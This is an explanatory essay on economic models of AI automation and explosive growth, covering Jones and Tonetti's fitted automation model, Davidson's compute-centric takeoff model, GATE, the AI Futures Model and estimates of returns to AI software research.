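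Trammell found an error in the published proof for partial automation and corrected it without changing the condition. In December 2025 Charles Jones gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, which produced a shorter correct proof.

The paper also considers a fourth route, in which an AI improves only its own intelligence. If these improvements speed up later ones, intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. But most production requires physical tasks, so output explodes only if the AI can also speed up progress in physical work without running into a fixed limit.

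### Tasks, searches and physical laws that resist

Some tasks may never pass to machines. Growth could still be faster than today's, but the routes that depend on complete automation would close.

Even with complete automation, ideas could remain hard to find, for two reasons that Aghion and colleagues separate. One is that researchers must learn more and more before they can add anything new. An AI that can absorb far more knowledge than a person might escape this problem. The other is that the easy ideas have already been found, and a better researcher "wouldn't change what is in the pond". Measurements of research productivity combine the two, so a β estimated from human research may be too high for machines, but those measurements alone can't show by how much.

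Physical laws could also limit improvement in an essential task. The fastest supercomputer of 2016 did about 180 billion times as many operations a second as Colossus, a British code-breaking machine of 1943. Power plants improved only modestly over the same decades, and thermodynamics limits how much better they can get. Economic growth didn't accelerate despite the gains in computing. This comparison supports a σ below one, but people still did a large share of the tasks in that period, so it is weak evidence about an economy in which they do almost none.

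*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) objects that people who argue from physical limits rarely say how much acceleration those limits would allow. Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than a five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the earth's surface in sunlight, which leaves room for about 12 more doublings. Those doublings would take 430 years at 2 percent growth a year, but only 18 years in an economy that doubles every 18 months, as in Hanson's last case. They also note that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today. If that share stayed at 5 percent after full automation, growth would settle at 20 times the growth rate of technology instead of rising without limit. The multiple is about 1.5 when capital earns a third of income. Natural limits of this kind could rule out a singularity and still permit growth of 20 percent a year.

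The paper's appendix adds that automation could weaken the incentive to innovate. Suppose each innovation has one step that machines can do and another that needs people, and inventors profit only until a newer product replaces theirs. As machines speed up their step, replacements arrive sooner and the reward for the human step shrinks. In the extreme case, people stop doing the human step and growth tapers off. Trammell replies that copying and replacing other people's inventions could run into bottlenecks too.

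### Whether the last human task matters

These objections are strongest if the human share of research tasks stops shrinking at some level above zero. If people always keep 1 percent of the tasks, growth may be very fast for a time, but with σ below one it eventually falls back to the rate that growth in the number of researchers can support.

The outcome can be different if the human share keeps shrinking. In the earlier research example, the human share halved every 20 years and technology doubled every five. Suppose instead that the first halving takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. As long as machines stay plentiful, technology's doubling time falls from 5 years during the first halving to 2.5 years, 15 months and 7.5 months during the next three. After these four halvings, in year 37.5, people still do 3 percent of the research. The halvings continue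 without limit as year 40 approaches. People still have some tasks at every date before then, but those tasks never stop the acceleration.

The halvings might speed up in this way because research itself produces automation. Aghion and colleagues leave out this feedback by fixing the pace of automation in advance. Trammell's review reports that when better technology also automates more research, growth explodes for some parameter values. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, published by the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), made an early version of this argument, that fast enough automation would let capital and technology drive accelerating growth by themselves. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast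 enough. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, include the same feedback but fit their model to American history. In their fitted model, the remaining human tasks make the acceleration remarkably slow.

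## Jones and Tonetti: a forecast built on seventy years of past automation

Jones and Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, estimate how much automation contributed to American growth after 1950, then fit a model of the next century to the result. They are still revising the paper. They warned in the January 2026 version that the numbers would change and in the March version that they might, and Charles Jones's Stanford page lists another version, dated May. The slides Jones presented that month have somewhat faster growth paths than the March version.

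### Which tasks machines took over

Jones and Tonetti measured the automated share, f, using Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They first asked it to list a hundred or more tasks essential to a sector, such as engine assembly and windscreen installation in the car industry. Each task had to be one that people could do in principle and that existed both in 1950 and today. They then asked what fraction of each task machines did in one year of every decade. The automated share is the unweighted average of these fractions across all tasks.

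| Year | Tasks done by machines | Tasks left to people | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 67% | 35% |
| 1975 | 55% | 45% | 33% |
| 2000 | 72% | 28% | 33% |
| 2023 | 81% | 19% | 42% |

These figures are for American private business as a whole, where the human share shrank by about 1.7 percent a year. Capital's share of income hardly moved until 2000, as we would expect if machines kept taking over tasks while each automated task kept getting cheaper. In recent years machines did more than 85 percent of the tasks in making computers and electronics, but only about half of those in retail.

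### How much growth came from automation

Total factor productivity is the part of output that economists can't attribute to the amount of labour and capital in use. In American private business it grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023.

In the model, firms hand a task to machines when people and machines cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the person would have. This gives

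productivity growth = baseline + capital's share × machines' lead

where the baseline is the rate at which people get better at given tasks, plus everything else that raises productivity, such as better products. The machines' lead is how much faster they improve than people do.

Jones and Tonetti separate the two terms using labour productivity, which rose by 2.3 percent a year after adjusting for labour's share of income. Concentrating people on fewer tasks contributed to this rise. As in the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, that effect equals the yearly shrinkage of the human share divided by 1 − σ. With shrinkage of 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, the effect is 1.7 / 0.7, or 2.4 percent a year, which leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent. The machines' lead must then be about 3.6 points a year to produce total growth of 1.2 percent.

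For this calculation, Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour, on average, as those people keep. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and mathematics are easy for machines and hard for people, while walking is the reverse. If the assumption holds, the baseline is at most −0.1 percent and the machines' lead is at least 3.6 points. A baseline near zero is plausible, because a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices than one in 1950.

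If machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, they would have become extremely good at the same third of the work, and spending on that third would have shrunk to almost nothing. Capital's share of income would have fallen to about zero by 2023, so further improvements in machines would have hardly mattered. Productivity growth would have been 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87 percent (calculated from unrounded figures). Stopping automation in 1987 would have cut later productivity growth by at least half in cars, retail and software, but by only 20 percent in computers, because baseline growth there was as high as 9 percent a year.

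Automation therefore accounts for none of past productivity growth if we count only the switch from people to machines, but for most of it if we include the machines' later improvement. In a February talk, Jones and Tonetti attributed around half of all economic growth to automation. Economic growth includes growth from capital accumulation as well as productivity growth.

### What unlimited software would be worth

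The same equations give the gain from making some tasks infinitely productive. As in the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, every task puts a drag on output. A task's part of the total drag equals its share of spending, and output is the total drag raised to the power −σ/(1−σ). If tasks with a share s of spending become infinitely productive, their drag disappears, the total falls to 1 − s of what it was, and output rises by a factor of

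(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti put software at 2 percent of the economy and cognitive work at one third, which is half of the two thirds of income that goes to labour.

| σ | Gain from software (s = 2%) | Gain from cognitive work (s = ⅓) | Gain from half of all inputs (s = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% | 700% |

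The last column is relevant to Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones treats cognitive labour as half of all inputs in the published version and finds that replacing it would raise output by 19 percent. This implies a σ of 0.2. In the May slides, however, he puts the gain from infinite software at 2 percent, which requires a σ of 0.5.

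These gains are small partly because the formula assumes that people who lose cognitive jobs stop working. If they moved into the other half of human work and did it as well as the people already there, labour on those tasks would double, and with σ at 0.3 the gain would be 48 percent instead of 19. Retraining would take time, but over decades the larger figure is the better guide.

Weak links also make losses much larger than gains. With σ at 0.3, unlimited software would add less than 1 percent to output, but losing nine tenths of all software, with no time to find substitutes, would cut output by half. Jones argues that the risks of AI may therefore arrive sooner than its benefits. For example, someone using a powerful AI to hack the financial system would need to break only one link.

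### A model of the next century

For the forecast, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function. Research takes a constant fraction of the economy's output, so it uses the same mix of tasks as everything else, and when machines take over a task, they do so in goods production and research at the same time. This greatly simplifies the model, but it excludes the case in which machines take over AI research years before they take over nursing or construction.

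New ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly. In the version of the model fitted to private business, a 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas raises the productivity of machines by 4.13 percent and of people by 0.5 percent. As machines improve, firms use them for more tasks. This raises output, which brings more money for research and leads to more ideas. Diminishing returns slow the cycle. The model sets λ to 1 and β to 3, based on the estimates of Bloom and colleagues, so the stock of ideas doubles once for every three doublings of research effort.

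We can't infer from history how automation will end, so Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities. In one, machines eventually do every task. In another, 3 percent of tasks can never be automated. In the baseline case, the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking toward zero but never reaches it.

Jones and Tonetti also use two speeds. The slower one continues the past trend in private business, where machines' lead grows by 3.6 points a year. In the faster one, the whole economy has the 9.5-point lead that they estimate for the computer industry. In the May slides, Jones calls a similar fast case "Moore's Law Everywhere".

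| Case and year | Growth, March version | Doubling time | Growth, May slides | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past continues, 2020 | 2.0% | 35 years | 2.0% | 35 years |
| Past continues, 2075 | 2.5% | 28 years | 2.6% | 27 years |
| Like computers, 2020 | 4.2% | 17 years | 4.7% | 15 years |
| Like computers, 2030 | 6.1% | 12 years | 7.3% | 10 years |
| Like computers, 2040 | 9.6% | 7.6 years | 13.0% | 5.7 years |

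If past trends continue, 55 years of accelerating growth shorten the doubling time of income per person by only seven years. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve, and income takes 139 years to double.

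The dates in the fast case are hypothetical. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth at more than twice its historical rate. If the economy started to behave like the computer industry in 2030 instead, the same path would presumably run about ten years later.

The slow case has a different problem. Jones and Tonetti assume, based on introspection, that people get better at given tasks by 0.5 percent a year. Since the baseline is −0.1 percent, everything else must have lowered productivity by 0.6 percent a year. In the model, this unexplained drag fades slowly to zero. Growth rises by only half a percentage point by 2075, so the fading drag could account for much of the increase, depending on how fast it fades.

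### The strength of the feedback

Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback in an index of increasing returns. In the slow case, a 1 percent rise in income raises research spending by 1 percent, which eventually adds a third of a percent to the stock of ideas. Those ideas make machines 1.38 percent more productive and people 0.17 percent more productive. Each percent of improvement in machines raises income by 0.57 percent (capital's share divided by labour's share), and each percent of improvement in people raises it by 1 percent. Together they add 0.95 percent to income, so the index is 0.95. The same steps give 2.06 in the fast case.

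Growth explodes if the index is above one. Below one, growth is semi-endogenous and lasts only while the population grows.

An index of 0.95 still implies very high long-run growth. Feedback would eventually multiply the effect of population growth by 19, so a population growing by 1 percent a year would support growth of 19 percent, with income doubling every four years. An index of 0.90 would give 9 percent and an index of 0.98 would give 49 percent. These estimates are too rough to show whether the long-run rate is 9 percent or 49 percent, or whether growth explodes. This uncertainty matters less for this century than it might seem, because the economy moves toward its long-run rate so slowly.

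Even with an index of 2.06, an explosion takes decades. A simple equation with the same index and initial growth rate reaches infinity after 1 / (1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years. In the full simulation, which tracks capital and ideas separately, the explosion takes about 40 years.

### Why the three endings look alike for so long

In the slow case, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years because they differ only in what happens to the last few percent of tasks, those hardest for machines. People did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. If that share kept shrinking by 1.7 percent a year, it would reach 3 percent after about 108 years. The decline speeds up in the simulation, so the share gets there sooner, but for several decades machines take over the same tasks on every path. In the fast case, where the share initially shrinks by roughly 4 percent a year, it reaches 3 percent within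 46 years, and the paths separate around the middle of this century.

Growth figures from the next few decades would therefore be weak evidence about whether people will always have essential work, but much better evidence about which of the two speeds is closer to the truth.

### How solid the estimates are

The value of 0.3 for σ comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy. One review reports an average of 0.3, and two more recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. When machines become cheaper, firms use them for new tasks as well as old ones, so these figures should be higher than σ, the elasticity between tasks, and are upper limits for it. Since the limits range from 0.3 to 0.7, a σ of 0.5 is still possible, which would make the gain from unlimited cognitive work 50 percent instead of 19.

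Jones and Tonetti also cite the falling share of income that goes to computers. This suggests that σ is below one but doesn't show how far below. If computing had grown a hundredfold relative to the rest of output and stayed in its old uses, its share of spending would have fallen by a factor of about 46,000 with σ at 0.3 and by a factor of seven with σ at 0.7. In either case, new uses must have made up most of the difference between that fall and the actual one.

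The automation rate is the less reliable number. Jones and Tonetti estimated it using ChatGPT, which in January they called the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the queries many times to get margins of error, but the March version has none. In their published instructions for the car industry, they tell ChatGPT to consider the fraction of farms that have automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture version. The result also depends on how finely ChatGPT divides up the work. If it lists ten kinds of clerical work and one kind of management, the automated share will be higher than if it does the reverse. Every task must date from 1950, so work that appeared later counts only as a new way of doing something old. The estimate therefore leaves out new tasks, which Nakamura and Zeira's model includes.

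An error in the measured automation rate could undo the main finding. When Jones and Tonetti halve the rate, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and they no longer report how much growth a freeze on automation would have prevented. The error would not have to be extreme. If machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950, half the measured rate would put them at 64 percent in 2023 instead of 81 percent.

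The two uncertain numbers, σ and the automation rate, also constrain each other. With σ at 0.5 and the measured automation rate, freezing automation in 1950 would have removed 134 percent of productivity growth, so productivity would have fallen. The baseline would then be at most −0.9 percent a year, which would mean that people, or everything else apart from machines, got steadily worse for seven decades. That is hard to believe, so either σ is low or ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation, but we can't determine which from the accounting.

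An earlier study of all American jobs by Hanson and Keller Scholl gives limited support to the steady pace of automation. As *No Recent Automation Revolution* on Overcoming Bias explains, a revolution should have changed how much automation there was, how fast it advanced or which jobs it affected, and they found no sign of such a change. But the study predates ChatGPT, and it doesn't show whether the human share shrank by 1.7 percent a year or by half that.

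### Whether AI will follow the same path

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between the two groups' forecasts largely to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts the model but rejects its use of history. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because AI systems now carry what they learn from one task to another. The data series end between 2017 and 2023, too early for this to have affected them much. Bayesian Investor also expects robots that do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030. After that, weak links such as energy would still limit growth, but human labour mostly wouldn't.

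The objection applies to both of Jones and Tonetti's speeds. Machines improve more quickly in the fast case but still take over tasks in the same order, with a long tail of difficult ones at the end. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably still do for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a confused dementia patient through the night. A machine that could learn most such jobs would remove much of the tail at once. Liu and Papanikolaou (2025) offer some evidence that AI will reverse past trends, predicting that it will favour occupations with lower pay and less education.

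If the human share of tasks fell from 19 percent to 3 percent in ten years, with plentiful machines and a σ of 0.3, the model implies that concentrating people on the remaining tasks would raise output 14-fold. That is growth of 30 percent a year, about what Bayesian Investor expects. So the disagreement is mainly about how soon machines can do the remaining tasks, and much less about the equations. Keeping machines plentiful would be difficult, though. With the model's investment rate, the capital stock initially grows by about 3 percent a year, so machines would have to become about a quarter more productive every year to keep up with output.

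Jones uses driving as his example of a task that is slow to automate. In 2005, self-driving cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. More than twenty years later, people still do most of the driving. A successful demonstration can therefore come decades before machines take over most of a task. But one slow case isn't enough to predict how long other tasks will take, especially if a single general system can learn many of them.

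## Davidson's takeoff model: from partial to full automation

Jones and Tonetti base their pace of automation on seventy years of history, while Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based his on the amount of computing used to train the largest AI system. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), his median estimate was that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

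Cognitive tasks include anything people do with their brains or could do remotely, so a plumber's diagnosis of a fault counts, but not the physical repair. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year, and if enough chips exist to replace everyone who does the task. Automating 20 percent of these tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year, so Davidson measures takeoff from a point when AI could already have a large effect on the world economy.

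### From investment to automation and back

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model measures AI progress in effective compute, the number of calculations that a training run would have needed with the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since then, one calculation today counts as ten. For the largest training run,

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

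Investment pays for chips and research that improves chips and algorithms. Training runs then get larger and produce AI that can do more tasks. Some of this AI produces goods and services, which makes the economy richer and pays for more chips. The rest works on hardware and software research, so chip spending, hardware and software all grow faster in the next round. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* uses the same kind of equation for goods, hardware research and software research, based partly on work by Aghion, Jones and Jones.

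Davidson estimates from past data that the returns to research, r, are about 5 for chips and 1.25 for AI software. The model lowers both toward zero as technology approaches physical limits. The chip estimate is close to the rough figure from Bloom and colleagues' data. The software estimate is less reliable because Davidson assumed that the efficiency of algorithms relevant to full automation doubles every 2.5 years, while most measurements in particular fields gave doubling times of one to two years.

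Investment follows rules that Davidson set in advance. When AI can do 6 percent of tasks, the world "wakes up" to its potential. Spending on chips then grows by 22 percent a year, hardware research effort by 17 percent and software research effort by 25 percent (all continuous rates). The share of the world's chips used for the largest training run also grows rapidly until it reaches a cap.

### The computing power needed for full automation

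The results depend most on two numbers. The first is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task, which Davidson puts at 10^36 calculations. This estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's earlier Bio Anchors report, which estimated training requirements by comparing AI with biological systems such as the human brain. The largest training run in 2022 used about 3 × 10^24 calculations.

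The other number is the gap between full automation and the 20 percent level. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, with anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. The evidence is thin and points in different directions:

- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing to train as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or a factor of about 100,000.
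- Among people, a brain 10 percent larger goes with about five more IQ points. Extrapolated a long way, a tenfold larger brain would add 120 points. An AI model ten times as large needs about 100 times the training, so the gap might be only 100.
- Some tasks may need training in which the AI works for months before it finds out whether it succeeded, while others need only seconds. That difference alone could make the gap larger than 100,000.

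### One run with numbers

With the best-guess values, AI can do 20 percent of tasks around 2039, when the largest training run reaches 10^32 FLOP of effective compute. Full automation requires 10,000 times as much. Companies can gain a factor of ten by using a larger share of existing chips for training. The remaining factor of 1,000 has to come from more chips, better chips and better algorithms. If AI never helps with research or production, these together raise effective compute about 2.5-fold a year, and full automation takes about eight more years. A more detailed simulation with more bottlenecks gives about 12 years, also without AI's help. With AI's help, it takes about five years, and full automation arrives in 2044.

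The table shows how the human share of tasks falls as automation proceeds. The last two columns give the resulting increase in output, excluding tasks that need physical equipment. The lower figure applies if AI produces as much per task as people do, and the upper figure if it produces an unlimited amount of everything it can do.

| Effective compute of largest run | Tasks left to people | Increase in output, lower case | Increase in output, upper case |
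|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 99% | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| 1.4 × 10^31 | 90% | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 10^32 | 80% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 5 × 10^33 | 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 10^36 | 0% | – | no limit from human tasks |

Davidson's best guess for the elasticity of substitution, σ, is two thirds instead of the one half used in the earlier examples, so weak links hold back output somewhat less and the upper limit is 1/(1 − f)³ instead of 1/(1 − f)². Weak links would remain even with no people involved, because some tasks need machines and equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no extra equipment would raise world output about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the computing power needed for experiments plays the role of equipment.

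The full *Takeoff speeds report* estimates when AI starts to add more to the growth of software research effort than rising human investment does. In a simplified version with σ at one, AI adds the growth rate of effective compute multiplied by f, the share of tasks AI does. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year, AI adds 25 percentage points when it does a quarter of the tasks, the same as the assumed growth in human effort. With σ below one, Davidson puts this point closer to 35 percent of tasks. Until then, most of the acceleration comes from people spending more.

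The last few years are much faster than the earlier ones. These are the median doubling times across Davidson's simulations:

| Time before full automation | Calculations per dollar | Algorithmic efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21 years |
| 5 years | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 year | 4 months | 2 months | 8 months |

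World output would probably grow more slowly than the model predicts, because the model leaves out delays in adoption. After full automation, Davidson expects AI to far surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks within a year. By then there would be enough AI researchers to multiply software research effort more than tenfold, and algorithmic efficiency could double in a month or less. These estimates do not show whether software progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips.

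### How long the transition takes

A single run doesn't show how uncertain the inputs are, so Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different input values. The table gives the results, along with Davidson's own probabilities after allowing for what the model leaves out. All of these figures assume that full automation happens before 2100.

| Percentile | All cognitive tasks, simulations | All cognitive tasks, Davidson's view | AI research tasks, simulations | AI research tasks, Davidson's view |
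|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 years | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 20th | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | 2.2 years | 2 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 3 years | 4.3 years | 5 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 10 years | 9.6 years | 12 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 20 years | 14.6 years | 25 years |

Davidson's own distribution is wider at both ends. A sudden jump in AI capability could make the transition very short, and the time needed to gather data, introduce AI and move people to new work could make it longer. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years instead of 2.9, a small difference given how wide the distribution is.

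The transition takes longer for AI research (here, research on hardware and software) because it starts earlier. Davidson thinks this research may be easier to automate than the average job. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the report, Davidson guesses that when AI can do 20 percent of all cognitive tasks, it may already do 40 percent of the tasks in AI research and make that research 1.8 times as fast. If it does only 20 percent of the research tasks, the research is about 1.3 times as fast.

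The computing power needed for full automation affects the length of the transition more than any other input. If full automation requires less computing power, the gap can't be as large, and companies can cross more of it by using more of the existing chips. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10^36 to about 10^31, the median transition shrank to 1.7 years. The size of the gap has the second-largest effect, followed by how much research effort is wasted when many researchers work at once, and then by the returns to software research.

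A larger gap makes the transition from partial to full automation slower but can bring full automation sooner. If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a larger gap means that AI can do 20 percent of tasks with less computing, so it starts speeding up research earlier. This speedup also reduces the delay caused by a higher requirement. With a requirement of 10^33 and a gap of 1,000, the predicted date is 2038. With a requirement a million times as large (10^39) and a gap of a million, it is 2050, only 12 years later.

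### What AI can do and what people use it for

In the model, AI starts doing a task as soon as it can readily do it, and the people it replaces move to other tasks at once. Davidson knew this was unrealistic. The post estimates that AI will go from being able to do 20 percent of tasks to all of them in about three years, but will take about ten to go from actually doing 20 percent to doing more than 95 percent, assuming it remains safe to use. Workers and firms will resist, and people will hesitate to hand important decisions to even reliable machines.

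Davidson expects shorter adoption delays in AI research because it has no customers to reassure and faces less regulation. If that is right, slow adoption elsewhere would hold back world output much more than it would hold back AI progress. Davidson gave a 15 percent chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before it could disempower humanity.

Slow reorganisation can also make the measured transition shorter. The tasks in a job depend on one another, and firms often need decades to rearrange work so that a machine can do 20 percent of it. If they have only a few years, AI may have to be able to do nearly the whole job before it can readily take over any part. Automation then reaches 20 percent late, when AI is already close to being able to do the rest.

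### Whether one scale can order all tasks

The model places every task on a single scale, and AI takes over a task once a training run is large enough. But AI's ability varies among tasks that people find equally hard. It does best where data are plentiful, memory matters and answers are easy to check, and worse where it can't practise in simulation or a mistake would be disastrous. As a historical parallel, Davidson's post suggests that machines may have taken over more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to doing the rest.

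Davidson replies that the gap already allows for this. If AI is far better at some tasks than others, the tasks are spread more widely along the scale and the gap is larger. He concedes that the evidence for a small gap, such as the comparison of brain sizes, is based on treating intelligence as a single quantity and so doesn't account for this unevenness.

The reply works for tasks that more training would eventually unlock, in whatever order, but not for tasks that need data nobody has collected or a new kind of algorithm. The model leaves out data and assumes that scaling up current methods is enough. If some essential tasks need new data or algorithms, the transition could stall near the end, however large the training runs become.

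The shape of the scale causes a further problem, because the model calculates the requirements for easy tasks from those for hard ones. If the estimate for full automation rises from 10^36 to 10^39 calculations while the requirement for 20 percent automation stays at 10^32, the formula lowers the requirement for the first 5 percent of tasks by a factor of about 12. Evidence that the hardest tasks need more computation shouldn't lower the requirement for the easiest ones, so the model's dates for early automation, and for the surge of investment that follows, deserve less trust than its estimate of the transition's length.

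### The 2023 forecast in late 2026

Davidson was too cautious about investment. The *Takeoff speeds report* said that nobody could have spent $100 billion on AI chips at the time because the industry couldn't make enough of them. By 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had a combined capital spending of several hundred billion dollars a year. Much of this pays for buildings and power, but it is still far more than Davidson thought possible. In the model's best-guess run, investors don't start rapidly increasing their spending on AI until the 2030s.

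Computing power has also grown faster than in Davidson's model, where the computing power of the chips made each year initially grows by about 57 percent a year after investors wake up. For AI chips alone, growth has been above 100 percent a year in recent years. Davidson counts all chips, so the forecast was off by less than the difference between these two figures.

Automation is harder to compare because nobody measures the share of tasks that AI could readily do, but growth in training compute allows a rough check. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing used for the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, or roughly twelvefold together. If that pace has held since 2022, the largest run in late 2026 uses around 2 × 10^29 effective FLOP, or a few times more if we count better algorithms from 2020 to 2022. On Davidson's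 best-guess scale, AI at that level can do at most about 1 percent of cognitive tasks.

That looks too low. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Part of the difference may come from letting models think for longer, which can substitute for a larger training run but isn't included in the best-guess run. But the simplest explanation is that 10^36 was too high. The version with a median of 10^31 fits better, and its median date for full automation is 2033, ten years earlier than the main forecast.

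### GATE: investors who respond to returns

Davidson called the model's investment rules "hacky", and the surge in spending since 2023 shows how much they matter. *GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, keeps the link between computing power and automation but replaces those rules, so that how much people invest depends on what they can gain from it.

The incentive to invest is very large. Davidson's figures for 2023 put yearly spending on hardware research at about $100 billion and on AI software research at about $20 billion, while AI able to do 20 percent of tasks could add $10 trillion a year. Investors who expected such AI would spend far more well before it arrived, without needing a wake-up date to trigger the increase. *GATE* limits how suddenly spending rises by including adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion more expensive. For example, building chip factories twice as fast may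 cost more than twice as much.

Epoch AI published *GATE* as an interactive tool for exploring many scenarios, including different policies, so its results depend on the settings a user chooses. Its approach explains investment better than a fixed rule does, but still requires an assumption about how well investors foresee AI's returns.

### The AI Futures Project: coding and judgement

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changed a different part of Davidson's model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) concentrates on AI research and separates coding from research taste, the judgement needed to choose promising experiments. The first stage ends with an "automated coder", which does all the coding. In the second, AI also overtakes people in research taste, and its better choices speed up progress further. The split between coding and taste resembles the earlier example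 of one person who writes code and another who decides on experiments, except that machines eventually do both.

The new model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous one, mainly because AI in the new model speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. After that, better judgement, or "research taste", could be enough to accelerate progress. If research taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, progress accelerates when m is greater than β, the strength of diminishing returns. The same condition applies to machine researchers in the idea production function, except that here the researchers get better instead of more numerous.

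Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose parameters that give a 38 percent chance of such an acceleration. In the median simulation, AI takes five years to get from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at almost every cognitive task. Lifland's own median estimate is only two years, and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, is 1.5 years.

The date for automated coding is even less certain. It depends on how quickly AI becomes able to do tasks that take people longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, points out in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that one parameter, which controls whether that progress speeds up, can move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR therefore built a simpler model that treats coding and research taste as one skill, but it can't show what happens after AI surpasses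 human researchers. METR suspects that directly measuring how much AI speeds up the people who use it could narrow the range of dates much further.

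## Software research with computing power held fixed

In Davidson's takeoff model, companies keep buying more and better chips as AI improves. New chip factories take years to build, but a company can use better software almost at once. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore asked how AI would progress if the stock of chips stopped growing on the day AI took over all software research. Software here means everything except hardware, including algorithms, training methods and data. Since people no longer do any of the research, the condition from the idea production function applies, so progress accelerates if the returns to research, r, exceed one.

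Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI that writes one paper a month and needs two papers to double the number of AIs the chips can run. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last (r of about 1.7), the doublings get faster, and infinitely many of them would fit into eight months. If each takes three times as many (r of about 0.6), the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.

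Progress can be rapid for a while even with r below one, because automation adds so many researchers at once. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper published by the research organisation GovAI, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's systems. The chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and AI systems use around 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day.

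Eth and Davidson guess that a workforce of millions would cut the doubling time of AI software from about six months to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers estimate r by comparing how many times software efficiency has doubled with how many times research effort has doubled. Erdil and colleagues fitted the idea production function to several kinds of software, including Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did the same for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers to measure research effort.

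| Field | Source | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Learning by trial and error | Erdil and colleagues | 1.6 | – |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.1 | – |
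| Logic problems | Erdil and colleagues | 3.5 | – |

The ranges cover 90 percent of the probability, or 95 percent for chess. The last three rows are less relevant because those programs mostly don't use the methods behind today's AI.

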